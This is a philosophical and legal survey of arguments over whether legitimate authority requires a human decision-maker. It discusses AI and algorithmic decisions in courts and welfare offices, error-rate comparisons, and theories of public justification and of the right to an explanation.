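# Arguments that legitimate authority requires a human decision-maker

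## What is meant by authority, legitimacy and a human decision

The central problem of legitimate authority, an old subject in political philosophy, is what gives a state or its officials the right to settle matters for other people and enforce the result. Writers on the subject long assumed that the officials would be human. Courts, welfare offices and other bodies can now hand some decisions to AI systems or simpler software, and some already do. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) gives an example from the English online service for money claims. When a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a judge reconsiders them only if a party asks. Many philosophers, lawyers and judges hold that power over people is legitimate only when a human decides. Their reasons are quite different, and comparing them requires defining some terms.

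### Power, authority and legitimacy

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests. A robber and a tax office both have power in this sense, but the tax office, if all is in order, also has authority, which is the right to make decisions that bind others and not just the power to enforce them. Legitimacy is the moral rightfulness of holding and using power over others. Stone and Mittelstadt use the word more narrowly, for the entitlement to hold power, but the wider sense suits the debate about AI better because many of the arguments concern how a decision is made. The decision-subject is the person about whom an official decides and who bears the effects.

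Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that power over them is rightful, and surveys can measure it. Social scientists who follow Max Weber often call this belief simply "legitimacy", which can mislead because the belief can be wrong. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen, for example, until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect perceived and actual legitimacy to differ especially widely for automated decisions, because people stop questioning a system they deal with every day and because computed results look objective.

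They also find that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or with quality. In the second group, Ari Waldman makes fairness a key requirement, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that automation undercuts the efficiency and expertise that justified giving agencies power, and Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan count poor predictive accuracy as a threat to legitimacy. The finding rests on these and other named works, not a systematic survey, and the criticism fits some of them better than others. Waldman and Kirsten Martin explicitly ask when the public *perceives* algorithmic policy decisions as legitimate, which is a reasonable question and does not confuse perception with legitimacy itself.

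It is a mistake to ground legitimacy in accuracy because accuracy, like fairness, concerns how power is used, not who may hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow this distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who separates who may hold power, how they must use it and for what ends. For example, a gifted investor would manage a reckless spender's finances better than the spender does, but still has no right to manage them.

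Stone and Mittelstadt's example is persuasive but proves a little less than they need. The friend already has a right to manage his own money, and your skill does not cancel it. But nobody has a right to judge their own claim for benefits, so someone else must do it, and skill looks like a good reason for choosing one outsider over another. Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, whom Stone and Mittelstadt cite on the opposing side, do tie the legitimacy of power to how well it achieves the right ends compared with the feasible alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt's second example works better. A magistrate may set bail and a man called Joe may not, however shrewd he is, because he has not been appointed. But a legislature could presumably appoint a machine, so showing that competence alone confers no authority does not settle what sort of thing can receive it.

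### Human decisions, machine advice and machine decisions

An official can decide alone, from the file and the hearing, or with advice from a machine, such as a risk score, a summary of the evidence or a complete draft. A machine can also decide, meaning that its output takes effect without any person judging the case. Chief Justice Niall of the Supreme Court of Victoria has described a spectrum from tools that support a judge to systems that replace one. The American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator", which Meliniotis discusses, is somewhere in the middle. In construction disputes argued on documents alone, it analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator then reviews, revises and issues.

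It is hard to keep a machine's advice from becoming the decision. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), her report to the General Assembly as UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, Satterthwaite points out that a summary playing down part of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard that part. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales, expects that a judge given 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). Various laws require some human involvement, and people disagree about whether signing a machine's recommendation satisfies the arguments for a human decision.

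Saying that a machine decides is also ambiguous, because somebody chose to use the machine. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the people who use such a system and the firms that design it hold the power. When American courts began to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, part of the state's influence over detention passed to the tool's maker, Northpointe. A welfare minister could keep authority over benefits, answer for it in parliament, and leave every individual claim to software. Humans would still hold the authority, but claimants would have no right to a human decision, meaning a right to have their own case decided by a person even if a machine would decide as well or better. Some arguments support only the requirement that humans hold authority, while others also support this right.

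The type of technology also matters. COMPAS is a predictive system. Such a system takes facts about a person, such as age and previous convictions, and computes a number, such as an estimated chance of a new arrest, from what happened with earlier people whose facts were similar. The number contains no finding about this person's conduct and no rule of law, and somebody still has to choose the threshold at which it leads to detention. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Given the case file and the statute, it can write out findings, cite the rule, answer the losing party's points and announce a result, in prose that may look just like a judge's. The typical failures differ too. Satterthwaite reports an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS misclassified Black defendants as high-risk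 at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, whereas a language model may cite a precedent that does not exist. The complaint that a machine gives no reasons applies directly to the risk score, but a critic of the language model has to show that the reasons it writes are somehow the wrong kind.

Two imaginary cases illustrate the decisions at issue. In the first, a woman whose illness makes it hard for her to walk and concentrate applies for a disability benefit, and the welfare office refuses because it finds that her condition falls short of the legal threshold. In the second, a court sentences a man convicted of burglary to three years in prison. Each decision could come from a human alone, a human with machine advice, or a machine. Either could wreck a life, but only the prison sentence condemns someone and takes away their liberty.

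Vos would treat the two differently. In a speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), he accepted that a government may use AI to decide the amount of someone's pension, but called a final judicial decision a person's last chance to challenge such a decision. He said people should give up a human judge only with fully informed consent and after Parliament has changed the law. His view seems to permit an automated refusal in the woman's case as long as a human judge decides her final appeal. The man would have a human judge from the outset unless he agreed otherwise. Satterthwaite's report cautions that a litigant with a "small" claim may depend heavily on the money, and should not have to forfeit a human judge because of the sum.

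### The claim to a human judge

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN committee that interprets the Covenant treats this right as absolute. Satterthwaite holds that a state meets this obligation only if people have access to a human judge, and she recommends that states uphold a right to one. Article 14 does not state that the judge must be human. Satterthwaite presents the requirement as what she "considers" and "believes" the right to involve, without deriving it in detail, and the judges she consulted agreed with her for different reasons. Some pointed to the human understanding that family cases need. Some thought that only a human finding of guilt could respect a defendant's dignity, and others that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision.

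Lawyers disagree about whether a right to a human judge already exists. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues that Article 14 and its European counterpart implicitly require a human judge and that states should now make the requirement explicit. Vos (2025), at Durham University, raised the possibility of amending the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people as AI advances, which makes most sense if the present text leaves the matter in doubt. International bodies have also issued non-binding guidelines. In December 2025, UNESCO published its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025), with the stated aim of strengthening "human-led justice". In the same week, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence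 for Courts* (2025).

Judges have been more emphatic. ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* recounts the South African family case FJL v TGO, in which Justice Ingrid Opperman dealt with a lower-court judgment that cited a non-existent case, probably invented by AI. She made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, but wrote that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent". She added that a judgment whose true author was a machine would breach the constitutional right to a fair hearing. The legal scholar Gabrielle Appleby took up the subject in her October 2026 essay *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

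In a June 2026 newspaper article, Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, mixes two kinds of claim. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his arguments that AI lacks the empathy judging needs and that people accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. The first concerns what makes a judge fit to judge. The second concerns perceived legitimacy, and it could stop being true. Vos predicts that it will, as litigants come to trust machine decisions once these prove as reliable as human ones. He still insists that courts should not impose such decisions on unwilling parties, so he evidently does not think that public trust settles the matter. The Supreme Court of Pakistan came close to saying that it does. In a 2025 judgment that Satterthwaite quotes, the court wrote that legitimacy "stems from the belief that a fellow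 human has truly listened". Read literally, this would let a machine judge become legitimate by being popular or by passing for a person. The court more likely meant that a human must in fact listen, and that claim needs an argument.

### The form the arguments share

Most of the arguments for a human decision-maker have the same skeleton:

1. Whoever holds authority over people must have a certain property.
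2. Only humans have that property.
3. So only humans may hold authority over people.

The arguments differ in the property they say legitimate authority requires. Sumption names empathy. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Peter Quinlan of Western Australia has suggested conscious experience, the felt quality of being someone. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, names the capacity to bear judicial responsibility in a speech summarised in *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (Supreme Court of Singapore, 2026). The inference is valid, so the dispute is about the premises.

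Meliniotis accepts that AI systems may well become more accurate and more consistent than many human tribunals, and he thinks an objection based on today's errors will not last long. He argues instead that legitimate adjudication has threshold conditions, chiefly a "responsible human author" who can own the result as their judgment and answer for it. Including the word "human" in this condition excludes software by definition. The argument must therefore rest on the ability to own a judgment and answer for it, and on the further claim that software cannot have this ability. Meliniotis defends that claim by arguing that a system that matches patterns does not believe the reasons it produces or understand itself as bound by law.

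Three questions sort good versions of the argument from bad ones.

A property may be desirable in a decision-maker without being required for legitimacy. Meliniotis counts empathy and wisdom among the virtues of an excellent judge, but their absence does not make a decision illegitimate. A clerk who correctly applies the rules when refusing a woman benefits seems to act rightfully even if he feels nothing for her. Some decisions don't even require reasons. English courts will enforce an arbitrator's award without them if the parties have agreed to that, although those parties, unlike criminal defendants, chose the process. A property may also matter for one decision and not another. The capacity to condemn, for example, might matter only for sentencing. Functionalists go further and doubt that any hidden property matters if the machine's output is equivalent to a competent human's. Aziz Huq's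 view that people are owed the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, also challenges the first premise.

Human officials may lack it. Legal realists have long held that judges decide on grounds they do not disclose and rationalise their decisions afterwards. A caseworker with a target to meet may read the woman's file without sympathy. The natural defence, which Meliniotis makes, is that a human adjudicator may fall short of the ideals of judgment but can still take criticism and do better. That is true, but he still has to explain why a capacity that nobody exercised in her case should matter to the woman whose claim was refused.

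Farooqui claims that *current* AI systems cannot supply reasoned judgment, empathy and accountability. If correct, this supports a rule for now, which would need fresh evidence with each generation of systems. A permanent bar on machine authority requires a property that no machine could ever acquire. Conscious experience might be one, but that depends on an unsettled theory of consciousness. Membership in the human community is a safer candidate, since no engineering could supply it, but the argument then depends almost entirely on showing why authority should require membership at all.

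## The argument that preferring humans is a bias that costs accuracy

Requiring a human decision-maker may lead to worse decisions. This may have happened in Flint, Michigan, where the city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city dropped the tool and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq begins *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) with this case, then searches at length for a justification for such a right and does not find one.

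The better decision argument, which grew out of his article, starts from what people can fairly demand of an official decision, which is that it be accurate, unbiased, respectful and so on. Whether a human or a machine better meets those demands is a question of fact, and the answer varies with the kind of decision. Where the machine does better, a right to a human decision is a right to worse treatment. The argument is therefore an objection to the claim that whoever holds authority must have some special human property.

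The argument is hard to rebut because its defenders can answer most objections by saying that humans have the same faults. If a critic objects that a machine is biased, a defender can reply that humans are biased too and that software is easier to fix. If the critic objects that the machine treats people as numbers, the defender can reply that human officials in benefits offices do the same.

### Huq's search for a justification

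People choose every machine's training data, the outcome it predicts and the threshold for acting on that prediction, so if any human involvement were enough, every decision would already be a human one. Huq therefore interprets the right to a human decision as requiring human judgement after the machine has classified the person, and asks why human judgement should matter at that point. He is discussing predictive tools that a state uses on large numbers of people, in welfare offices or bail courts. He sorts the possible reasons into four groups: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person judged, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society at large.

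Huq thinks the evidence on accuracy mostly favours machines at tasks that both humans and machines can do. He cites research on domestic violence arraignments which estimated that replacing judges' forecasts with a machine's could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He adds that American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors across all cases tolerably low, and do not promise each person a correct result. A tool may still make its mistakes disproportionately against one group, as ProPublica found with COMPAS. Huq takes this seriously but regards it as a problem of equality that human judges share. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect forecaster, human or machine, can equalise every common measure of error between them.

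Huq finds more promise in the interests of the person being judged. He borrows an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and the mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq argues that even a seemingly obvious right, like Taylor's to that person's attention, has to be judged by everything it causes, including the errors that human reviewers add. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges back the power to depart from a simple formula. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Probation officers who override risk scores tend to make the forecasts worse. Restricting review to people who lost does not solve the problem, because people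 with bad claims (Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors) will ask for it too, and a reviewer cannot reliably tell them from the Catherines. And where only a fixed list of facts is legally relevant, a claimant with an unusual story can add nothing that would change the result. Huq would rather spend the money on testing the system and correcting the fault for everyone.

This reply is weaker than it looks. The probation officers were overriding a forecast, and forecasting is what statistical tools do well. Whoever helped Taylor was checking whether the information about her was true. The override studies don't suggest that people are bad at this kind of checking, and a system could pass an audit of its overall error rate and still have her file wrong. The sentencing figures show that judges differ, but Huq concedes that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without some view about why we punish.

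Some people want a hearing whether or not it changes the result, but Huq doubts that this supports a right to a human decision either. He argues that a rushed hearing before a powerful stranger who dislikes you may be more humiliating than a form, and that the wish for a human listener may fade as people get used to machines. He adds that people might hope for mercy but have no right to it. In a footnote, he considers the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan's view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as responsible equals. Huq does not find this idea compelling, but he admits that he may have no complete answer to it because he offers no full theory of the state's legitimacy. The leading case against a right to a human decision therefore leaves the question of legitimacy largely open.

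A machine's decision may be objectionable because of how the machine reached it, even when the decision is right. One objection is that the machine has no reasons. Huq answers that states constantly act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street, and that a machine's designers supplied its reasons in advance. A second objection is that the machine judges people by their resemblance to others. Huq illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the actual colour. The owner, who is out and knows only that proportion, would have the same evidence whatever the colour was. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's deters nobody, because the evidence against them stays the same however they behave. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no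 grounds for complaint.

That seems hasty. A man convicted of burglary because most men with his record are burglars could complain that his own conduct made no difference to the verdict, and that complaint doesn't depend on deterrence. But it would apply equally to a human judge who convicted him on the same statistics, and a machine can also be given evidence about the individual.

Human decisions may also have benefits beyond the individual case. They slow down a state that could otherwise use its power with very little effort, guard against blind trust in software, and let the law develop as judges meet new situations. They might also keep power from concentrating among those who own the data. Huq sympathises with much of this and objects mainly to the proposed remedy, a right to a human decision. He argues that individuals separately choosing whether to exercise a right are a poor check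 on large institutions, and that audits or measures aimed directly at concentrated power would work better. He accepts that keeping a human involved may be wise in particular settings, such as the use of lethal drones.

Huq tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, for whom it means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Huq's machine must have sound training data, meet the industry's ordinary standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce these requirements in court. He would keep machines away from decisions where there is too little historical data, nothing measurable to predict, or an ethical judgement to make. The last exception covers much of what courts do. Huq wrote before language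 models could produce a passable judgment, and it is unclear whether he could still defend that exception as a technical limit.

### From a right to a duty

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese named the argument in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review. He reads Huq as defending a right to the better decision, which leaves out some of Huq's caution. He expects people to one day demand a right to machine decisions, at least where the alternative is a perfunctory official or a wait of several years. His evidence includes eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is a doubtful guide to government, since a benefit claimant, unlike an eBay customer, cannot go elsewhere if she is unhappy.

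Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that people should have a right to demand AI, and institutions a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms humans. She would sometimes forbid human intervention altogether. She finds it perverse that lawmakers insist most on a human when the stakes are highest, because that is when mistakes do the most harm. She proposes comparing humans and AI on the same six points: present performance, the number of people they can serve, opacity, how easily we can trace their failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She says critics of AI usually examine only the machine's failings.

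Lobel's best example comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot, so the rules require autopilot where an error would be most dangerous. In aviation, though, everyone agrees that the goal is to avoid collisions. Lobel writes of achieving "agreed upon goals", but her list of candidates for automation includes criminal justice, where people disagree about the goals.

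### Noise, bias and the price of an error

A fair comparison needs some way to add up errors of different kinds, and statistics supplies one. Suppose that many assessors, each working alone, score the same claimant's disability on a scale of 100 points, and that the true score is 50. Bias is their average error, so if their scores average 52, the bias is 2. (The word has nothing to do with prejudice here.) Noise is the scatter of the scores around their own average, measured as a standard deviation. Each assessor's error is the shared bias plus a personal deviation. Squaring it gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and a cross term, and the cross term averages out to zero because the deviations do. Hence:

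mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A human panel with a bias of 2 and noise of 3 has a mean squared error of 4 + 9 = 13. A machine that gives this claimant 52.5 every time has a bias of 2.5 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 6.25. Although the machine is more biased, its error is less than half that of the humans. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, argues that removing this unwanted variation is one of the main attractions of algorithms.

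The result depends on comparing one machine with one human. If the assessors' deviations are independent, averaging several scores divides the squared noise by the number of assessors. Four assessors tie with the machine (4 + 9/4 = 6.25), and five do better (4 + 9/5 = 5.8). A welfare office could hardly afford five assessors for every claim, but a court might want them before sending someone to prison for decades. Consistency also has a drawback, because the machine will repeat its mistake when a claimant reapplies, whereas a different human assessor may be more accurate. And "no noise" describes a fixed risk score better than a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently twice.

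If human officers would get 150 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong and a machine would get 100 wrong, insisting on humans leads to 50 more errors, or one for every 20 claims. Suppose every claimant benefits from having a human decide. Someone who simply adds up benefits and harms should then prefer humans only if that benefit is at least a twentieth of the harm that a wrong result does. It is easy to believe the benefit is that large when the harm is a week's delay, but much harder when the harm is a winter without heating, especially if the claimant never meets the officer who reads her file.

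The difference of 50 is also a net figure. If human and machine errors are independent, both get the same 15 cases wrong. Switching to the machine then corrects 135 human mistakes and adds 85 new ones, so the decision also depends on how much weight to give the complaints of those 85 people. The kind of error matters too. Suppose the 150 human errors are 50 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful awards, while the machine's 100 are 80 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful awards. The machine makes fewer mistakes overall but leaves 30 more disabled people without money. Which is better depends on how bad it is to refuse someone who qualifies, compared with paying someone who does not. Criminal courts make this choice openly when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets more guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison.

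### What researchers have compared

The best-known comparison of judges with a machine, now mostly of historical interest, is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. They trained an algorithm on some of several hundred thousand New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and tested it on others. It predicted from a defendant's age, criminal record and current charge whether he would miss his court date if released. In their simulation, using the algorithm could reduce "crime", by which they chiefly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

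But outcomes are known only for defendants whom a judge released. Nobody knows whether a man who waited in jail would have come back to court, and the judge may have noticed something about him that was not in the file. Kleinberg and his co-authors partly solved this problem. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. So they took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose some of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compared the results with the stricter judge's. The outcomes for all these defendants are known, but the comparison tests only whether the algorithm is good at choosing additional defendants to jail. The estimate of how many jailed defendants could safely go free still depends on assumptions about people whom no judge released.

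The bail decisions could be judged against a clear standard, since New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return. Tests of language models as judges usually lack such a standard. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

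The human sample was small, at about eight judges for each version, and GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of 2026. More importantly, Posner and Saran measured what moves a decision-maker, and that isn't the same as accuracy. If sympathy is legally irrelevant, the model did better. If good judges sometimes let it soften a harsh precedent, the humans did. A Washington Post article, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, noticed the same ambiguity and suggested that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be one and the same. Posner himself doubts that language models will replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

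### When a preference for humans is a mistake

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to rely on a machine that performs better than a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term in 2015 with experiments in which people lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing similar forecasting errors. Lobel adds other likely causes: attachment to the status quo, giving losses more weight than gains, distrust of anything artificial, and overconfidence in one's own judgement. She also warns against the opposite error of adoring algorithms.

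She cites experiments in which patients would accept worse health care to have a human make the decision, and treats this as irrational. It might be, but the choice alone does not prove it. A patient who wants a doctor because he thinks the doctor is more accurate is mistaken if the machine is more accurate. But he might know the error rates and still give up some accuracy to get something else, as people do when they stay with a family doctor instead of travelling to a better one. A reasonable test is to tell people the error rates, see whether they still prefer the human, and then ask what they hope to get from that choice. Flint's residents, for example, chose badly if they only wanted to get rid of their bad pipes.

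Who bears the extra errors also matters. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq says that, on its face, this is an opt-out. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claimants opted out, and that their cases were typical. The expected number of extra errors would be five instead of 50, and any wrongful refusals would fall on people who had accepted the risk, though wrongful awards would still cost the public money. So a right that people may waive is much easier to defend against the better decision argument than a ban on machine decisions, even if some of those who use the right are making a mistake.

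### Whether anyone knows what "better" means

The better decision argument works only if we can recognise a better decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Courtney Cox (2026) argues that we often can't. Hercules is the ideal judge imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Cox does not simply favour human judges, since she also argues that their published reasons often differ from their real ones.

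Her case rests on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what ought to be done that remains when all the facts are known. A self-driving car's sensors might establish exactly who will die if it swerves and who will die if it doesn't, and its designers could still be unsure whether it should swerve. Normative uncertainty differs from disagreement, because a judge sitting alone can be unsure. It also differs from the technical problem of making a machine do what we want. Cox illustrates that problem with a children's programme in which the children ask a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but failed to specify it, whereas a designer with normative uncertainty doesn't know what the machine should do.

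Engineers and policymakers tend to respond by picking the most plausible theory and building it in. Cox thinks this is irrational for two reasons. First, suppose a judge is 51% confident in a theory that allows either side to win and 49% confident in one that allows only the plaintiff to win. Both theories permit a ruling for the plaintiff, but a machine that follows only the favoured theory might rule for the defendant. Second, the machine would ignore how much is at stake, which could matter in the disability claim. Suppose an officer is 90% confident that the statute should be read literally, so that paying the woman would be a small misuse of public money, and 10% confident that its purpose should prevail, so that refusing her would be a grave wrong. If the wrong is 50 times as bad as the misuse, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 from refusing and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from paying. The officer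 should therefore pay, but the machine would refuse because it follows only the more plausible reading.

This arithmetic assumes that both theories measure wrongs on a common scale. Cox admits that rival theories often share no scale, and that nobody has a general solution. This also weakens her own side's case, because if nobody knows how to weigh such theories, we have little reason to think that benefits officers weigh them properly. Cox suggests only that wise judges perhaps do. Where the arithmetic does work, a programmer could build it into the software too.

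Cox's argument about timing is stronger. An official can learn from one case and treat the next differently, while a designer who fixes an objective has settled thousands of cases in advance. But the same freedom produces noise. Two claimants may get different results because the officer learned something between their cases or because the officer was tired, and the formula penalises both kinds of variation equally. Cox accepts that advance rules are sometimes best. For instance, drivers should decide before they set out not to swerve for squirrels. She also thinks that machines designed to be unsure of their objectives, and to ask people questions, might eventually suit courts. Her argument therefore weakens confident claims that a machine decides better, but it does not show that a human must decide.

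It also casts doubt on the error counts. Somebody had to determine that 150 of the 1,000 human decisions were wrong. A payslip settles a dispute about income, but when the dispute is about whether an illness is severe enough, the answers counted as correct usually come from doctors or an appeal tribunal. A machine that scores well against those answers is good at predicting what those people would say. It may well be more accurate than a hurried caseworker, but the score cannot show that it judges better than the doctors or the tribunal.

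Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to what such measures leave out. They think that people who want to replace human decision-makers wrongly picture a machine as a human without the bias, when machines decide in a fundamentally different way and often keep the bias. They also think that relying on data that can be counted changes the decision itself. An office that wants to know whether the woman can work may record how many metres she can walk, because it can measure that but not how exhausted she is afterwards. A machine could then become extremely accurate about how far she can walk rather than whether she can work.

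Solove and Matsumi add that some human traits that cause serious problems are also very valuable. The sympathy that moved the federal judges could be one, since it might lead a judge to favour a charming defendant or to notice a hardship that the rules overlooked. They also doubt that algorithms will ever be ready for the moral and emotional side of decisions about people, though this is a tentative prediction. Their complaint about numbers applies more to a risk score than to a language model, which can read a claimant's own account of her day. It also applies to many human officials, who can't record a claimant's exhaustion on a form that has no place for it.

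## Why those who hold power owe reasons to the people they decide about

The complaint that a machine gives no reasons matters only if officials owe people reasons, and Huq doubts that they do. Philosophers who believe in such a duty defend it on different grounds, which affect who is owed an explanation and what it has to contain.

### Public justification

The political philosopher John Rawls started from the fact that free and equal people disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life good, and that careful thought won't end the disagreement. If a law could be justified only by one side's beliefs, everyone else would be subject to that side's will. Public justification is the requirement that power be defended by reasons that those subject to it could accept. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) illustrates this requirement with an example from the philosopher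 David Estlund. Even if the Pope has a direct line to God, it does not follow that a state may use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because they can reasonably reject the doctrine even if it is true.

Binns applies this idea to software. Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down a loan and the customer asks why. The bank could cite the system's past success, the science behind its psychometric test or even divine providence, and the customer might reject any of these. Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but if the customer's always did, a single sceptic could veto even an accurate and fair system. Binns argues that the bank must defend its system by standards of fact and value that all reasonable people could accept, such as widely accepted science and equality of opportunity. Complaints must meet the same test, so a tenant who used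 to get flats easily because landlords favoured his religion could not object that a new scoring system ignored it.

The test works well for excluding reasons but often doesn't settle which of the remaining ones should prevail. Fairness towards taxpayers can support a strict threshold for disability benefit, the needs of ill people can support a generous one, and a reasonable person could accept either value. Binns also leaves open exactly which principles everyone shares, which is much of what philosophers dispute about public reason.

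Rawls's version also requires only that an acceptable justification be available. If a welfare officer refused a claim out of spite and a lawyer later found an acceptable justification, the refusal would meet this requirement, but something would still be wrong with how the office had used its power.

### Why a justified outcome is not enough

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that even well-meant power exposes people to wrongful interference, places some above others and reduces a community's control over its own life. He therefore thinks that good ends alone do not normally justify it. Officials must also exercise power in the right way, which means staying within limited powers, following rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike, showing people the evidence against them, and being open to challenge and removal.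 They must also have the right to exercise it, which for Lazar comes from democratic authorisation when power is used to govern.

He then argues that citizens must be able to check the last two standards. If a state always reached good decisions but its citizens couldn't possibly find out how it reached them or who made them, Lazar thinks it would fail both standards almost by definition. People can't hold an official to a rule unless they can tell whether the official followed it. Lazar adds that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. That seems too strong, since a secretive official might be scrupulously fair, but the point about holding officials to rules is enough for his argument.

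Lazar argues that authority must also be public. He imagines a town whose computer picks 100 litter constables at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell the constable from an impostor, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. He seems right, but a badge and a public register would solve the problem without anyone explaining how constables decide whom to stop. Explanations of how officials decide matter mainly for checking that they use their power in the right way.

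The final step is to distinguish an explanation of how and why a decision was made from what Lazar calls a "mere justification", which gives only the reasons the decision was permissible. Suppose the woman's condition does fall short of the threshold for benefit, but the officer never opened her file and refused every tenth claim to meet a target. The medical facts justify the refusal, but only an explanation would reveal the target. If the refusal was wrong, it has no sound justification, but that may be when people most need an explanation.

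Lazar thinks that officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person they decide about. He allows that if officials rightly refuse someone but use an improper procedure, she will often have no valid complaint of her own, although everyone else does. Officials need not explain every decision if they could do so when asked, and they may explain the system as a whole, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. His argument therefore gives strong support to public scrutiny of the welfare office, but much weaker support to the woman's demand for a letter telling her why she lost.

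### What individuals use reasons for

Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that the woman herself has a claim to an explanation. Vredenburgh begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He could not have avoided breaking a rule nobody had told him about, and he cannot prove himself innocent of an unknown crime. Her real-world example is from Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex proprietary model for rating teachers in 2009. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

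These people lacked what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that let people influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and contest mistakes. To influence a rule or contest how it was applied, people need to know what the rule is and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what people generally have to do to get the result they want. A rejected borrower, for instance, needs to know whether the lender gives more weight to debt relative to income or to debt relative to the size of the loan.

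Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough to challenge a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, an American, applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment agency. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. They would not know what the test was supposed to measure or why using it might be unlawful.

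She holds that this interest supports a right only if it is important enough, explanations are necessary to protect it, and providing them is not too great a burden. She thinks it is important enough when people cannot avoid an institution that has great power over their lives, such as a court or welfare office. To limit the burden, she would let officials explain their rules in fairly general terms and would provide free experts to help people apply them. She cites existing law as evidence that the burden is bearable. American lenders, for example, already have to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit.

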